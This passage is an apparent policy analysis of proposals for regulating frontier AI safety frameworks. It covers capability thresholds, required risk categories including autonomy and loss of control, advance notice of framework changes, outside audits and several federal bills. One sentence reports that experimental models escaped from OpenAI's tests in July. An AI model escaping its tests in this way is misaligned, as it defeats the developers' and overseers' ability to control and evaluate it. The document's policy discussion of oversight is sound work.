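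They then apply it to Mythos Preview. On a score that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's best model went from 145 to 161 in 134 days, or about 44 points a year. The earlier trend was about 16 points a year, so progress was 2.7 times as fast as before. That is above Anthropic's factor of two, though only for about four months, and well below a factor of five. The scores don't show whether AI caused the acceleration.

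If lawmakers adopted this minimum, it might therefore require nothing of a company that had already crossed its own threshold, as Anthropic said in November it had. Basing the minimum on the laxest published threshold also gives companies a reason to publish lax ones. If OpenAI changed its threshold from five times the normal pace to ten, the common minimum could rise too.

ARI would avoid this by having the regulator use its own judgement instead of averaging what companies do. But under its plan, if a developer demonstrates a stronger safeguard, the regulator could respond by requiring it of everyone, which would bring back the ratchet effect.

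### A fixed list of risk categories

A fixed list stops developers from dropping a risk category but doesn't ensure that they do much about it. OpenAI's compliance framework lists manipulation as a risk, as the European Code requires, but has no tiers for it.

ARI's plan would make that harder. It lists five categories:

- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- cyberattacks;
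- automated AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

Developers would need thresholds for each category, stated in terms of a model's behaviour or test results. The regulator could add categories, but only Congress could remove them.

OpenAI's plan for federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), proposes that developers assess cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, misalignment and progress towards recursive self-improvement, but it leaves out manipulation.

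A fixed list forces developers to write thresholds even for risks they can't yet measure well. They might respond by setting a threshold that no model will reach, such as OpenAI's top level for persuasion in 2023, which was the ability to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. A list therefore works better if a regulator can reject such thresholds.

### Notice before a company loosens its framework

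SB 53 lets a developer explain a material change to its safety framework up to 30 days after making it. A stricter law could require the explanation 30 days before the change takes effect. Anthropic exempted sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4. If the stricter rule had applied, Anthropic would have had to announce the exemption earlier, delay the release or meet the old standard.

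Advance notice of a threshold change gives staff, journalists and regulators time to object, and makes it harder for a company to change the threshold after seeing a model's test results. A company that plans ahead can still announce the change well before it needs it.

But if promises are harder to withdraw, companies have more reason to start with weak ones, as Karnofsky said he would have done. Existing developers might also hurry to loosen their frameworks before the rule took effect. And it isn't always clear what counts as loosening. Anthropic's May 2026 revision of its threshold for novel weapons lowered the damage required but raised the ability required, so the company could have called it a clarification.

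ARI proposes a firmer limit, under which the regulator could relax technical requirements as safety research improves but could not let the public's margin of safety fall below the level set in the previous cycle. The limit applies to the regulator's minimum, so a developer could apparently still withdraw promises that go beyond it.

### Outside checks

Audits that check only whether a company follows its own framework can strengthen the incentive to promise less. If an audit raises the chance of a fine for a broken promise from 30 to 60 percent, the expected fine doubles. Illinois will require such audits from 2028, and OpenAI proposes them for the whole country.

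ARI wants examiners to check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the federal minimum. The second check would make a lax threshold risky for the developer, and ARI would let only the government do it. At the start, government examiners would also do all the checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, because ARI doesn't see a healthy market of private auditors yet.

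If a market for auditors develops, each developer would choose one auditor per risk category, and the government would eventually assign another. Developers would pay auditors through a government fund, and no auditor could earn more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. These rules should make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. They also require the government to hire many experts whom AI companies also want to hire.

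OpenAI's plan relies more on publicity. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models, would evaluate the most capable ones before release. It could recommend safeguards but not block a model, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. This would make a lax threshold less attractive. If CAISI found that a model could help a novice make a pathogen, the developer would have to explain publicly why it had added no filters.

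But if CAISI missed its deadline because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty. OpenAI also wants federal law to override state laws on the same risks. That could end New York's power to write rules for safety frameworks before the state has used it.

Audits remain voluntary in California. Moses explains that SB 813, signed in September, sets up a system of state-approved auditors but doesn't oblige any developer to hire one. Another law, AB 1405, requires auditors to register from 2029. The November recommendations would make outside checks compulsory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

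### The bills before Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford compare three federal bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. An earlier bipartisan draft, from June, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

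The SAFE AI Act would change threshold choice the most. Models would have to meet government standards, and government evaluators inside the companies would test them before release and before internal use. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, whereas Anthropic's threshold for AI research only measures the pace of progress. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill as a minimum that states may exceed, with civil penalties for violations.

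Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. A developer would then gain little from setting its own threshold high, because the regulator would decide whether the model was safe enough. But a rule that applies only to releases would miss models that a company uses internally, like the experimental ones that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July.

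Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verifiers and sets no legally binding federal safety standards. It therefore leaves developers the most freedom of the three, although the government could still block a model.

| Proposal | Would it set legally binding minimum standards? | Who would check? | Could the government stop a model? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
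| ARI's plan | Yes | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private auditors | Yes, in an emergency and subject to court review | Proposal |
| California's recommendations | Yes | Independent testers | Yes, in an emergency | Becerra has promised quick action from January |
| OpenAI's plan | Not for thresholds | CAISI and private auditors | No | Proposal |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes | Government evaluators | Yes | Discussion draft with sponsors from both parties |
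| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verifiers | Yes | Senate bill, not passed |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Independent verifiers | Yes | House bill, not passed |

None of the three bills is likely to become law soon. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of it would not take effect for 18 months.

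The federal government already blocks the release of some models without a law of this kind. ARI writes that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria. Developers can't plan safeguards around criteria they don't know, so this power has little influence on where they set thresholds.

### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

There is a serious case for SB 53's approach. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues warn that governments that act too early may entrench ineffective policies, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so SB 53 lets them design their own practices and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

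AI tests go out of date quickly. In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 failed all 15 attempts at the simulated network attack. Five months later, Mythos Preview completed it in most attempts. Models now score about 93 percent on Cybench, an older set of hacking problems, so it can no longer distinguish between strong models. A developer can replace an outdated test in a week, but a law that named one could soon be useless.

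For biological risk, a numerical threshold fixed in law could be worse than a company's judgement. Anterola and colleagues could not set a minimum threshold because no available test is hard enough for current models, widely validated and broad enough to cover a whole attack. They mention a doubling of people's performance as one possible trigger. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised people's scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, but the trials were so small that chance could explain the difference. A law that required safeguards only at a factor of two would not have required them for Opus 4, but Anthropic added them.

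Mild consequences may also make developers more honest, which could help explain OpenAI's "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's announcement about its AI research threshold. If developers had to pause after crossing a threshold, they might test their models less thoroughly or judge the results as leniently as the German banks judged their loans.

ARI tries to protect honest reporting by proposing that no developer be penalized for a truthful disclosure alone. But its plan would also halt development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A company could therefore still lose far more from an honest report than from a fine, so the government would need to run its own tests.

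Developers' expertise is a stronger reason to have them help design the tests than to let them decide how much danger is acceptable. ARI similarly distinguishes between giving developers input into standards and letting them write the standards. The argument from bad measures is stronger for some risks than for others. A regulator could set a minimum threshold for cyberattacks now, using a test it can replace without new legislation. For biological weapons, it could let developers keep proposing thresholds, require them to justify each one, and reject any that are clearly too high.
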